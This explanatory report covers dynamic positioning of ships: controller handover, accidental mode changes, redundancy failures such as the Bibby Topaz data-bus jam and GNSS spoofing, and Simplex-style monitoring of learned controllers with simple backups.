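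Crews sometimes forget that the model needs this time. According to IMCA (2018), the crew in one incident gave the system very little time to rebuild its model after someone had switched DP to standby by accident. *From incidents to innovation* (Colling, Tolonen and Koponen) explains that the manufacturer ABB avoids the wait by updating the model continuously while the crew steers by lever or joystick.

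The standby also needs the right integral term in its PID rule. Call this term I. The standby's command is then:

u = Kp·e + I + Kd·(de/dt)

At the moment of transfer, u should equal the active controller's command, u_active. Rearranging gives the value the standby has to maintain:

I = u_active − Kp·e − Kd·(de/dt)

Suppose a current pushes the ship east with 200 kN. The ship is 1 metre east of its target and moving back at 0.05 metres per second. Counting west as positive, e is 1 and de/dt is −0.05. The active controller commands 220 kN, and the standby's gains are Kp = 60 and Kd = 600, in kilonewtons, metres and seconds:

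I = 220 − 60 × 1 − 600 × (−0.05) = 190 kN

The standby's first command is then 60 + 190 − 30 = 220 kN, the same as before. If the integral term I were zero, the first command would be only 30 kN, and the sudden 190 kN drop in thrust would let the current push the ship away. With the ship at rest, the proportional term alone could balance the current only at 200 ÷ 60 = 3.3 metres off target. The integral term would then have to build up to bring the ship back.

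The opposite mistake can be worse. Suppose the standby uses a different position reference, which reads half a metre further east than the active controller's. The active controller keeps the ship where its own error is zero, so the standby measures a constant error of 0.5 metres that it cannot correct. If the standby's integral term accumulates that error with a gain of Ki = 0.5, the term grows by 0.25 kN every second. After an hour it is 900 kN too high, and transferring control to the standby would start a drive-off. Tracking the active command with the formula above prevents this build-up, which is called integral wind-up.

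Many controllers have more internal state than a single integral term. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) describes a more general method for a turbine with two controllers running in parallel. When the turbine switches controllers, the method sets the incoming controller's internal state so that its hypothetical last input and output match the real ones as closely as possible.

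Alternatively, each controller can calculate only the change in the command, while a shared integrator adds up the changes, so the total carries over when control switches. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) reports smooth switches between two control laws this way, both at rest and mid-manoeuvre. On a DP ship, though, the shared integrator would be another part whose failure could disable both controllers.

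All these methods assume that the last command before the switch was a good one. That is reasonable if a computer suddenly stops working, because its last command was probably fine, but not if a learned controller has just started to drive the ship off position. If the network in the example had been commanding 900 kN instead of 220 kN, the formula would give I = 870 kN. The conventional controller would then begin with the same 900 kN push, far more than the current requires, and drive the ship past its target to the west.

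The standby should then use its own estimate of the environment instead of the old command. With 200 kN for the current, its first command would be 60 + 200 − 30 = 230 kN. Thrust would drop sharply, but in this case the drop would correct the error. The standby's estimate depends on the thrust actually produced, which is a good reason to keep the IMO's requirement for thruster feedback.

### Not knowing which controller is in command

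In 2016, a drilling rig left automatic DP without its crew realising. According to HSE's *Some Ergonomic Issues of DP Vessel Controls* (2016), somebody had accidentally pressed the button for manual control, even though it needed two pushes. The crew immediately noticed the rig moving and started looking for a technical fault in the DP system.

*Some Ergonomic Issues of DP Vessel Controls* (Hadfield, 2018), a later paper of the same title by an HSE inspector, gives the timeline. The button was two desks away from the operator, whose screen mainly showed the message "THRUSTER NOT READY". After one minute, the crew alerted the drill floor. After three, the rig was 8 metres off position, the limit for an emergency disconnection, and they began to cut the drill pipe and release the rig from the well. They finished disconnecting at five minutes, and at six they discovered that the rig was in manual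 control and could steer it. A supply vessel had been pumping fuel to the rig throughout, and the crew had to arrange its disconnection too.

A clear alarm can help an operator quickly correct an accidental switch to manual control. The US Coast Guard describes an operator who was silencing a series of alarms and double-pressed "manual" by mistake. The "manual" button was about three-quarters of an inch from the button for silencing alarms. An alarm reported that all thrusters were in manual control, and the operator had the vessel back in place within about a minute, after it had moved 13 feet (4 metres).

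On the diving ship with the notepad, the displays made the problem harder to see. Switching off "surge" also switched off the alarms for fore-and-aft movement, according to NOPSEMA's *Vessel loss of position while diving* (2016). The rings on the screen, which should have shown the ship leaving its position, moved with it instead. The ship had also lost position in 2009 through a similar mistake.

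The regulator's *Error tolerance in dynamic positioning systems* (NOPSEMA, 2018) reports 14 more cases of accidental mode changes in IMCA's incident data for 2000 to 2016. In five of them, somebody had put a clipboard or notebook on the console. The diving ship's operator had rated this kind of event "unlikely". NOPSEMA also surveyed 28 vessels and rigs in Australia and found that 96% relied on double-press buttons, although most had added other protection. Some had visual mode notices that a less experienced operator could easily miss.

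Plastic covers are the cheapest remedy. HSE inspectors found that most of the vessels they visited originally had none, and Hadfield writes that owners usually glue them on because drilling into the console might void the warranty. Manufacturers can also add a confirmation window or a spoken message announcing the new mode. Unlike the message, the window adds a step to a deliberate change of controller, which could matter in a drive-off.

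Accidental changes have continued despite these measures. IMCA's *Inadvertent act causes loss of DP once again* (2025) asks manufacturers for covers or confirmation windows, much as the regulators had years earlier. A learned controller with a conventional backup would give crews another mode to keep track of, and in calm weather the ship might behave much the same under either controller. In October 2026 IMCA published a case in which a class 2 ship was leaving a wind farm when its master noticed that it was running in "Backup Mode" and had to ask the bridge team and an electrician about it.

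## Why do ships with redundant DP systems still lose position?

When ships with redundant DP systems lose position, it is often because their duplicate parts share something, such as a data line, a power supply, a satellite signal or a program. Sometimes the equipment is adequate but the crew has not set it up to survive a failure. Bambach counts poor configuration among the key causes.

### What the incident reports can show

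IMCA has collected confidential reports of DP events for more than 30 years. It received 260 reports for 2025, 20% more than the year before. They came from 177 vessels, one of which sent nine reports.

By December 2025, IMCA had received 227 of these reports, and that month it published a count by main cause. Thrusters and propulsion accounted for 60, power for 44, computers for 33 and position references for 30. The ten categories add up to 222, not 227, so the figures are slightly unreliable. IMCA classed 67 of the events as incidents, meaning the ship lost position or heading. Most of the others were less serious, such as faults that removed a ship's redundancy but left it in place.

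In these reports, "main cause" means only the direct cause. IMCA's *IN 1729* (2026), a note on the reporting scheme, gives the example of a thruster that stops because its power module is faulty. The main cause is propulsion, but the underlying cause is electrical. The distinction matters most for human error, which was the main cause in 12 of the December reports but the secondary cause in 35.

The 67 incidents don't show that redundancy fails about 30% of the time. Many of the failures that redundancy absorbed are probably missing, because crews have little reason to report a generator that stops without affecting the ship's position. The snapshot also doesn't separate the equipment classes, although IMCA's *DP event reporting form* includes a question about class. Some of the 67 ships may have been class 1 and so had no redundancy.

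The reports also don't give an incident rate per operating hour, and IMCA doesn't publish the hours with its counts. Ships of one design could report 20 incidents and ships of another five, and the first design would still be safer if its ships had worked more than four times as many hours.

Trends are also hard to interpret. IMCA received only 71 reports from 54 vessels for 2014, according to Offshore Engineer's *DP incidents still under-reported*. The number of reports has nearly quadrupled since then, but DP ships are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous, so most of the increase probably comes from better reporting. Comparisons with future years will be even harder because IMCA changed its list of main causes in 2026 to match the chapters of a ship's FMEA.

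IMCA analyses the reports in more detail once a year. Its *Dynamic positioning station keeping review* (2025) covers the events of 2024. IMCA had finished the next review, covering 2025, by February 2026, but it does not seem to be publicly available. Individual cases are more useful than the totals for understanding why redundancy fails.

### The jammed data line on the *Bibby Topaz*

On the evening of 18 September 2012, the *Bibby Topaz* was holding position in a 30-knot wind with two divers on the seabed and a third in the bell. The times below come from Bibby Offshore's own account, *INCIDENT TIMELINE*, which someone reposted on the gCaptain sailors' forum.

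| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **22:10** | DP alarms sound on the bridge, and the dive supervisor orders the divers back to the bell |
| **About 22:12** | The ship is drifting, and dive control loses communications and video from Diver 2 |
| **22:17** | The crew regains control by hand, about 240 metres off position |
| **22:40** | The ship is back near the template |
| **22:48** | Diver 1 and the bellman have Diver 2 inside the bell, unconscious but breathing |

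Diver 2 was without gas or hot water from the ship for about 36 minutes.

The ship's control computers exchanged data with the sensors and thrusters through input/output modules, electronic units that convert sensor signals into data and computer commands into electrical signals. The modules sat in three cabinets and communicated over a data bus, a line that many devices share. The bus was redundant, so a break in one line should not have mattered.

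However, doubling the bus did not prevent a module from blocking it. HSE's *Warning to offshore industry on blocking of data communications in dynamic positioning* (2013) explains that a module with access to both lines can block both if it keeps trying to transmit, so other devices can't get their messages through even though the lines are intact. HSE describes an alternative, the dual star, in which modules may not have to share a line. The warning doesn't name the ship, but the trade publication Riviera identified it as the *Bibby Topaz*.

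According to IMCA, investigators traced the jam to one or more modules in the third cabinet but never found a definitive cause. They did find a loose fuse connection, cable shields not connected to earth, and a cabinet not earthed to the hull.

HSE thought this was probably a single failure, which a class 2 ship should survive. The company blamed the "combined effects of unique faults", Maritime Professional reported. Both could be partly right, because the poor earthing may have been there for years before something else triggered the jam. But if one module could block both lines, the ship did not meet the IMO's 1994 rule that data links should not be able to bring down all the computers.

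The control system did not detect the jam, so it did not try to clear it. Switching to another computer would not have helped, because every computer needed the same bus. The jam also blocked incoming data, so the computers lost the gyrocompasses' ready signals and then the ship's heading and position. They could not measure the drift or command the thrusters to stop it.

When the modules lost contact with the computers, their fail-safe state set the thruster commands to zero, as the classification rules required. Zero is a sensible setting if one module fails, since the other thrusters can compensate. On the *Bibby Topaz*, all the thrusters received a zero command, so the ship drifted.

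Holding the last command might have kept the ship closer to the divers. Take the 10,000-tonne ship from the earlier examples, with wind and current pushing it at 200 kN. Ignoring the resistance of the water, its drift after one minute is:

all thrust stops: ½ × (200 kN ÷ 10,000 t) × (60 s)² = 36 metres

last thrust held, load then changes by 10%: ½ × (20 kN ÷ 10,000 t) × (60 s)² = 3.6 metres

No fixed output is safe in every situation. Holding the last command, for example, could drive the ship off position if that command was a short burst against a gust or came from a faulty controller.

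The engineers checked the thrusters and found no faults. The master and chief officer then steered the ship back by hand, presumably because the manual controls did not depend on the jammed bus. The crew restored automatic DP by switching its power off and on. The people involved said the accident had changed their idea of the worst case for a DP control failure.

The manufacturer issued new firmware for the modules, and other ships installed it. One of them, a class 2 diving ship, later lost position anyway. The diving contractors' association ADCI (2013) reports that the ship's operator had pressed the button for manual control.

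### When satellite receivers agree on a false position

Position references can also fail together. IMCA's *IN 1730* (2026) distinguishes two main forms of interference with satellite navigation, jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position or gives a poor one. Spoofing transmits false signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position that may look valid and steady. Jamming usually gives the crew some warning, but spoofing may not.

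Suppose a ship meets the IMO's rule with two satellite receivers and an acoustic reference, and its computer uses the median of the three readings. A false signal then shifts both satellite positions 8 metres to the east. The table gives each reading in metres east of the target, with negative numbers for west:

| | Satellite 1 | Satellite 2 | Acoustic | Median | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
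| **Before spoofing** | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Spoofing starts** | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| **After DP responds** | 0.2 | 0.0 | −7.9 | 0.0 | −7.9 |

The ship is in the right place until the computer moves it in response to incorrect satellite readings. The satellite receivers then show the ship on target, and the acoustic reference appears faulty even though it is the only correct one. If the software rejects any reference more than 5 metres from the median, it will discard the acoustic reading.

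If a laser replaced the second satellite receiver, the readings might be 8.1, 0.1 and 0.0. The median would be 0.1, and the ship would stay where it was.

IMCA recommends giving diverse references equal weight. Some DP systems give more weight to steadier references, and that can make spoofing worse. Suppose each satellite reading normally varies by 0.5 metres and the acoustic one by 1.5 metres. If the software weights each reference by one over the square of its variation, the weights are 4, 4 and 0.44:

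estimated position = (4 × 8.1 + 4 × 7.9 + 0.44 × 0) ÷ 8.44 = 7.6 metres

With equal weights the estimate would be 5.3 metres, which is better but still wrong, because two references depend on the same signal.

A sudden jump of 8 metres is fairly easy to detect, because a large ship can't move that far in a second. IMCA suggests combining satellite receivers with inertial navigation, which tracks movement from the ship's own accelerations and turns. A slow shift is harder to detect. If the false position moved east by 2 centimetres a second, DP would push the ship west at the same speed. The ship would be 8 metres off target in under seven minutes, while its distance from the target, as measured by satellite, would stay close to zero throughout.

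A backup controller doesn't solve this problem if it uses the same position references. IMCA warns that automatic fallback modes based on satellite data can keep using a false position unless somebody checks it against an independent source. A learned controller and its conventional backup could therefore follow the same false signal.

Spoofing and jamming have become a regular problem in some regions. IMCA's note lists the Baltic, the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean, the Red Sea and the Arabian Gulf, and adds that an attack may affect several ships at once. In December 2025, IMCA's DP committee identified the waters around Venezuela as a new hotspot.

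Incident reports also suggest that external factors are becoming a more common cause, although the size of the increase is unclear. According to IMCA's February 2026 minutes, external factors rose from 1% to 7% of secondary causes and contributed to 21% of incidents. The minutes don't explain how the 7% and 21% figures are related. They attribute most of these cases to spoofing, problems with satellite corrections, and scintillation, a flickering of satellite signals in the upper atmosphere that gets worse when the sun is active. But external factors were already the secondary cause in 8 of the 138 reports (6%) counted in IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 03-24* (2024), so the rise may be smaller than the minutes suggest.

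Satellite receivers can fail together even without an attack. DP ships mostly use differential receivers, which apply corrections calculated at ground stations. IMCA's *Guidance on Position Reference Systems and Sensors for DP Operations* (2020) says these corrections typically remain valid for no more than 20 seconds. If two receivers use the same correction service, an interruption soon affects both. IMCA's *Position reference systems* describes another shared cause, on a ship where somebody had connected two satellite systems to one antenna.

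Having different types of position reference helps only if the crew is using them. IMCA's *Prepare for 2025 solar activity* (2024) describes a class 2 ship with three satellite receivers, two acoustic systems and a laser. The crew had selected only two of the satellite receivers for DP, and both dropped out together. IMCA's *Common mode failure of DGNSS* (2017) describes a ship on which two satellite receivers froze at the same moment, but that ship was also using a laser and left the area safely under DP.

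Crews can sometimes add a different kind of position reference during a failure. When one ship lost satellite corrections on two receivers and had only intermittent ones on a third, its crew stopped work and landed an underwater robot on the seabed to provide a steady acoustic reference. According to IMCA's *New equipment, unexpected consequences*, the acoustic reference and the third receiver were enough to hold position.

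### When the vote goes wrong

Acoustic references can outvote satellites too. An IMCA *Case Study* on confusion between position references describes a ship that was using two satellite receivers and two acoustic systems, all weighted equally, when both acoustic positions started to drift. The software took the median of all four and could not tell which pair was wrong. The operator then deselected one of the good satellite receivers, which left the two faulty acoustic systems with a majority.

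The operator could easily remove the wrong system, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two satellite receivers correctly show the ship on target, but two acoustic systems read 6 metres too far east. The median is halfway between the pairs, at 3 metres east, so DP moves the ship 3 metres west. The satellite receivers now show the ship 3 metres west of its target and the acoustic systems show it 3 metres east, so both pairs appear to have drifted by the same amount. If the operator then removes a satellite receiver, the median follows the acoustic systems and DP moves the ship another 3 metres west.

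One faulty reference can move a ship even when the other two are right. The September 2024 bulletin describes a ship in a wind farm using a satellite receiver, an acoustic system and a laser. A crane blocked the laser's view of its reflector without causing trouble, but when the crane moved away, the laser locked onto a different reflector and the ship moved 4.5 metres. The crew repeated the test and got the same result each time, unless they deselected the laser before it found a reflector again. IMCA doesn't explain why the two correct references failed to prevent the move.

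### Shared power supplies

The class 3 ship whose two battery-backed supplies charged from the same half of the power plant had a similar weakness. If that half blacked out, the other half would still power its thrusters, and the batteries would keep the main computers running. But the batteries are only required to last 30 minutes. If nobody restored the charging supply in time, the main control system would shut down while half the thrusters still had power.

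Half an hour may not be enough, since 38 minutes passed on the *Bibby Topaz* between the first alarm and the injured diver's return to the bell. A class 3 ship also has a backup computer with its own battery supply, but somebody has to switch to it by hand.

This finding came from a trial, not an accident. IMCA's committee discussed the difference between control system redundancy and power system redundancy, and agreed that its guidance might need to be clearer. It also noted that class rules were moving towards stricter separation, so some older ships may have such an arrangement and still comply with the rules they were built to.

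Shared power supplies have also caused trouble at sea. IMCA used the heading "Common Power Supplies" for the case of the ship that lost all six thrusters behind a pipelaying vessel. In October 2026, IMCA reported that another ship had lost two gyrocompasses at once and had received alarms from a 230-volt backup supply at the same time.

The software that manages the generators can also defeat redundancy. The September 2024 bulletin describes a class 3 drilling rig running four of its eight generators, each at about 45% load, when a large wave hit. The power management system started a fifth generator and connected it, then disconnected the other four. If the generators were the same size, the load before the wave was already 180% of what one could supply (4 × 45%). The fifth generator overloaded and the rig blacked out. Three more generators were already starting, so power returned within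 12 seconds and the rig moved only 7 metres.

### One program on many ships

A software fault can affect every ship that runs the same version. IMCA's *Dynamic positioning (DP) system failure* (2011) reports that after an incident on one vessel, the owner decided to modify the DP software on several vessels in the fleet. The notice leaves the technical details to the manufacturer's bulletin, so it is weak evidence of how the fault worked, but it does show that one incident can reveal a weakness shared by other ships that have had no trouble.

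In one case from the 2024 bulletin, a class 2 supply ship was working beside an offshore installation in a 3.2-metre swell, with two satellite receivers, a radar and a laser as position references. Several waves in a row pushed it quickly out of position. All four references measured the movement, but the software's mathematical model of the ship had not predicted it. When the difference between the measured and predicted positions passed 5 metres, the software rejected all the references and continued with the model's estimate alone.

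The operator waited for the thrusters to bring the ship back. The screen showed only one line of alarms at a time, and the operator had missed the ones about the references. When the ship began to move away faster, the operator switched to the joystick and steered the ship to safety. The manufacturer already knew about this weakness in that software version and had improved a later one.

The ship had four position references, more than its class required, and they used three different principles, but all four had to pass the same test. The test can catch a reference that suddenly jumps. Widening its limit to 10 metres might have kept the good references during the waves, but it would also have let through larger errors from a bad one.

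### Failure analyses that miss the fault

Class 2 and class 3 ships should have an FMEA, which should reveal these shared weaknesses before an accident, but analysts sometimes miss them. IMCA's *Power management system dynamic positioning (DP) incident* (July 2002) describes a class 2 diving ship that had trouble keeping position because of a fault in the system that manages its generators, while two divers were working inside the steel frame of a platform.

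After a series of DP incidents in the British North Sea that year, HSE reviewed how the industry demonstrated redundancy. It examined FMEAs, trial reports and recent incidents, consulted people in the industry, and looked at methods used elsewhere. HSE's *RR195* concludes that the approach was right in principle but had several weaknesses in practice, and recommends an industry standard for specifying, managing, performing, verifying and updating FMEAs.

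According to Offshore Engineer's *OCIMF Publishes New Guidance on DP System Failures*, the HSE review showed that companies were not applying the existing guidance consistently. OCIMF, an association of oil companies, has since published its own guide to checking FMEAs. IMCA first published its *Code of practice on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)* (2002) as ordinary guidance and upgraded it to a code of practice with a checklist in May 2024.

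That September, IMCA reported a blackout on a class 3 ship that had followed its approved FMEA. The ship was 100 metres from a floating oil production vessel. The crew had chosen a class 2 configuration, with the bus-tie breakers open and four generators split equally between two power sections. An alarm sounded for one engine, and then both switchboards lost power at almost the same time. The ship drifted two nautical miles, fortunately away from the production vessel, and the engineers needed two hours to restart the engines.

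The fuel on both sides of the ship contained water. A fuel tank's vent pipe ran through a ballast tank full of water, and years of corrosion had made holes in the pipe. Water leaked through it into an overflow tank, which was connected to the fuel tanks of both power sections. Opening the bus-tie breakers had separated the sections electrically, but contaminated fuel could still reach both through the overflow tank.

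A class 3 ship is supposed to hold position when a pipe fails. IMCA asked whether the FMEA could have identified the problem, and whether different valve settings would have limited the problem to one side. The fuel purifiers should also have alerted the crew to water in the fuel. They were running on both sides, but their controller still had its factory settings, with water monitoring switched off.

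## How is a learned controller paired with a conventional one?

The standard design for such a pair is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between a more capable but untrusted controller and a simple, trusted one. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s for ordinary control software, which factories wanted to upgrade without stopping production.

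*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a typical case in which a company's researchers found a way to improve a product's yield and quality, but the line manager wouldn't install it. The last attempt to change the plant's software had halted the process, and the technician who wrote the program had left.

Voting between identical computers makes upgrades harder, a problem that Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. Take a DP system that uses the median command of three computers. If the owner puts a learned controller on one of them, the other two will outvote it whenever its command differs from theirs, even if its command is better. If the owner puts it on two, its commands will control the ship even when they are wrong.

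Their solution was to check the machinery's behaviour against a set of requirements instead of comparing the controllers' commands. Two controllers may therefore give different outputs as long as both meet the same requirements. In a group of three computers, one controls the machinery and the other two monitor how it behaves. If they detect a violation, they replace the controlling computer within two sampling periods of the violation becoming detectable.

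In one demonstration, a computer balanced an upright pendulum while members of the audience put bugs into its software. According to Sha and colleagues, these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

### Why the backup should be simple

Sha made the case for a simple backup in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides adapted from Sha's own, gives the premises. Complex software has more bugs, the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and every project has a limited budget. A simple formula fits these premises:

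R = e^(−C·t/E)

R is the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, and E is the effort spent developing it. A team that writes three versions has to split its effort three ways, so each version is less reliable.

The table applies the formula to three designs, each with the same total effort divided equally between its programs. The complex program has C = 1, the simple backup has C = 0.1, and t = 1.

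| Design | Chance of failure, total effort 10 | Chance of failure, total effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **One complex version** | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| **Three complex versions with a majority vote** | 16.7% | 0.26% |
| **One complex version with a simple backup** | 0.36% | 0.004% |

In the left-hand column, the complex program that has a backup fails 18% of the time and the backup fails 2%, so both fail together 0.36% of the time. With enough effort, a vote between three versions does better than a single version, as in the right-hand column. *Software Dependability* (Tröger, 2010), a lecture on Sha's model and its rivals, concludes that a single version always does better, but that is true only in the left-hand column.

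The backup's advantage depends partly on the generous assumption that the switch always recognises a failure. Three complex versions with the same perfect switch would fail 1.7% of the time at the lower effort and 0.003% at the higher, slightly less often than the pair with the simple backup.

However, the formula also treats the failures of different versions as independent, which is doubtful for programs that solve the same hard problem. Tröger describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program. After a million random tests, about half of the faults found involved two or more versions, because different people made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

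Also, the model describes programming bugs, and nobody knows what value of C would represent poor training in a neural network. The best reason for a simple backup is probably that engineers can check it thoroughly. It can be simple because it only has to meet the safety requirements. The Illinois slides compare this arrangement to power steering, where the driver must still be able to steer if the power fails, though the steering may become heavy.

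*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose there are two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The computer runs the fast program first and checks that its output is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the output is wrong or late, the computer runs the slow program instead, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

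A controller's command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore rejects a command from the complex controller if it might take the system beyond what the simple controller can stabilise. Otherwise, the monitor accepts the command without confirming that it is right.

The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. According to Sha, the 777 should fly under its normal controller only in conditions where the secondary one could keep it stable. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex more generally as a way to gain the features of one algorithm while keeping the safety of another.

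### Inside the limits but unable to stop

Applying Sha's rule to a ship requires giving the monitor the set of states the backup can handle. A state is everything needed to predict the ship's motion, which for movement along one line is its position and speed. Let p be the ship's distance east of its target, v its eastward speed, and L the limit for the job.

The constraint set contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment:

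A = {(p, v) : p ≤ L}

A ship that is within its safety limits may still be unable to avoid breaking them, because it can't stop at once. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver or controller could prevent the crash.

The recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup can still keep the ship within its limits. If the backup can slow the ship by a_b metres per second every second, a ship moving outward needs v²/(2·a_b) metres to stop. The recoverable set is therefore:

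S = {(p, v) : p ≤ L, and p + v²/(2·a_b) ≤ L if v > 0}

Suppose the limit is 10 metres and a_b is 0.05 m/s². A ship 8 metres out and moving outward at 0.5 m/s needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it will reach 10.5 metres. The ship is in the constraint set but not the recoverable set. At 0.4 m/s it would need 1.6 metres and stop at 9.6 metres, within the limit.

The recoverable set is forward invariant under the backup, which means that a ship that starts in the set stays in it for as long as the backup is in control:

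if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every t ≥ t₀

Here x is the state and t₀ is the moment when the backup takes over. The constraint set doesn't have this property, as the ship at 8 metres shows. The recoverable set also depends on the backup and the ship. If half the thrusters stop, a_b falls and the set shrinks, even though the limit is still 10 metres.

For most real systems, the set has no simple formula. Engineers can calculate a conservative approximation in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup from the current state to check whether it would succeed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the simulation only has to run until it reaches a smaller set that engineers already know to be safe, such as states in which the ship is almost at rest near its target. Calculating the set in advance needs less computing power at sea, while simulation handles changing conditions better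 but becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

### How late can the monitor switch?

The backup cannot slow the ship immediately, because the monitor has to detect the problem and switch controllers, and the thrusters have to reverse. During this delay, τ, a faulty controller may continue to accelerate the ship.

Suppose the ship starts at rest and the fault accelerates it at a_d. By the end of the delay:

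speed = a_d·τ

distance = ½·a_d·τ²

The backup then needs (a_d·τ)²/(2·a_b) metres to stop the ship. Adding the two distances gives the total excursion:

excursion = ½·a_d·τ²·(1 + a_d/a_b)

The example is a 10,000-tonne ship whose thrusters can push with 500 kN in any direction, ignoring drag. In still water, the fault and the backup can each accelerate the ship at 0.05 m/s². A current that pushes steadily with 200 kN in the direction of the fault raises the fault's acceleration, a_d, to 0.07 m/s² and lowers the backup's, a_b, to 0.03 m/s². The last column also assumes still water, but limits the learned controller to 100 kN while the backup keeps all 500 kN.

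| Delay | Still water | 200 kN current | Learned controller limited to 100 kN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 seconds** | 5 m | 12 m | 0.6 m |
| **20 seconds** | 20 m | 47 m | 2.4 m |
| **30 seconds** | 45 m | 105 m | 5.4 m |

Doubling the delay quadruples the excursion, so saving a few seconds makes a large difference. The current more than doubles the excursion because it pushes the ship in the same direction as the fault and against the backup. Limiting the learned controller's thrust greatly reduces the excursion, but in a current the limit would have to apply only to corrections around the thrust that balances the current. Otherwise the learned controller couldn't hold the ship in place.

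If the ship is already at position p and moving outward at v, its speed after the delay is v + a_d·τ. The learned controller can keep control as long as:

p + v·τ + ½·a_d·τ² + (v + a_d·τ)²/(2·a_b) ≤ L

Suppose the ship in still water is 2 metres off target and moving outward at 0.2 m/s, and the delay is 10 seconds. The left-hand side is 2 + 2 + 2.5 + 4.9 = 11.4 metres. If the limit is 10 metres, the monitor has to switch now, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. If the ship were at rest in the same place, it would reach only 7 metres, and the learned controller could continue.

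The rule assumes the worst possible command throughout the delay. If the delay is 20 seconds, even a ship at rest on its target fails the test, because it could travel 20 metres. The owner would then have to shorten the delay, accept a wider limit or restrict the learned controller's thrust.

Monitors can be less pessimistic if they examine the actual command. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways to do this, including simulating the proposed command for one time step to check whether the system stays in the recoverable set. The monitor then blocks a bad command before it reaches the thrusters, although the thrusters still need time to reverse after earlier commands.

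The formula is optimistic about braking because it has the backup at full power until the ship stops, whereas an ordinary PID controller eases off as the ship slows down. With the gains from the earlier example (Kp = 60 and Kd = 600) and a constant integral term, a 10-second fault in still water would take the ship 5.4 metres off target instead of 5, and the ship would then swing about 1.4 metres past the target on the other side. A monitor that simulates the real backup would include both effects.

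Switching too early is also a problem, because each takeover interrupts the better controller. The designers of the collision-avoidance system that saved the F-16 measured how long it could wait before taking over. In a 1995 study described by Hobbs and colleagues, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

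### The main variants

Engineers have developed several versions of this arrangement, which differ mainly in what happens after a takeover and in how much the engineers must prove beforehand.

| Arrangement | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| **One-way switch** | The system stays within its limits whatever the learned controller does | A proven recoverable set and a correct monitor |
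| **Switch with return** | The same, with the learned controller in charge more of the time | As above, and a return rule that never conflicts with the takeover rule |
| **Backup plan checked during operation** | The same, even if the backup sometimes produces bad plans | A correct monitor, an accurate model and a safe plan to begin with |
| **Filter that adjusts commands** | The same, with the smallest possible change to each command | A recoverable set in a suitable mathematical form, and a solution in every control cycle |
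| **Several backups** | The same, with more freedom for the learned controller | A proven recoverable set for each backup, and known operating conditions |
| **Goal-reaching wrapper** | The system eventually reaches its goal and stays there | A fallback controller that provably does this on its own |

All these guarantees also require the ship's true position and speed, which a spoofed satellite receiver would not provide.

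### Giving control back

In the traditional Simplex architecture, according to Phan and colleagues, the backup stays in control permanently once it has taken over. That suits a diving ship, because a takeover is a good reason to bring the divers back to the bell, and returning control to the learned controller in the meantime would gain very little. On a ship that holds position for weeks, a one-way switch could let a single gust put the learned controller out of use until somebody resets it.

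Returning control as soon as the danger has passed can cause rapid switching, or chatter. Suppose the monitor takes over when the ship's predicted stopping point reaches 10 metres and returns control at 9.9. If the learned controller were still pushing outward, the monitor would take over again within seconds. The thrusters would keep reversing and wear out, and the ship would stay near the limit.

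Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the takeover condition ends. The F-16 system is latched briefly, until the aircraft is no longer on a collision course. Other systems require a reset supervised by a person.

Phan and colleagues propose two alternative conditions for returning control to the learned controller in their Neural Simplex design. The simpler one is that the system is well inside the boundary, for instance that the ship's predicted stopping point is back within 5 metres. The other is that the learned controller, simulated for some time ahead, would not trigger another takeover. On a ship, this simulation would need the right current and waves. If a sudden change in the tide had caused the network's error, a simulation with a steady current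 might not reproduce it.

Neither condition affects safety, because the monitor can always take over again. The choice does affect how often it has to.

Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network keeps proposing commands, which are not carried out, and the training program penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set. Phan and colleagues tested this kind of penalty on a simulated pendulum. They trained some networks on the backup's command in place of each dangerous one, and penalised others for their own dangerous commands. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, networks trained the first way issued at least one dangerous command every time, while those trained with the penalty issued none.

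That suggests a backup can hide a network's mistakes during training if the network is never penalized for them, but the result comes from one simple task. Retraining at sea would also raise the certification problem that Martinsen and colleagues faced, although the safety guarantee would still hold.

### Checking a plan instead of the backup

It can be very difficult to prove which states a complicated backup can recover from. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* by checking each of the backup's plans instead of the backup itself.

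In every control cycle, the learned controller proposes a command. The backup then builds a plan that starts with that command and continues with its own commands, which should keep the system safe. The monitor checks the whole plan against a model of the system. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command, so the learned controller remains in control. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the monitor continues with the last plan that passed.

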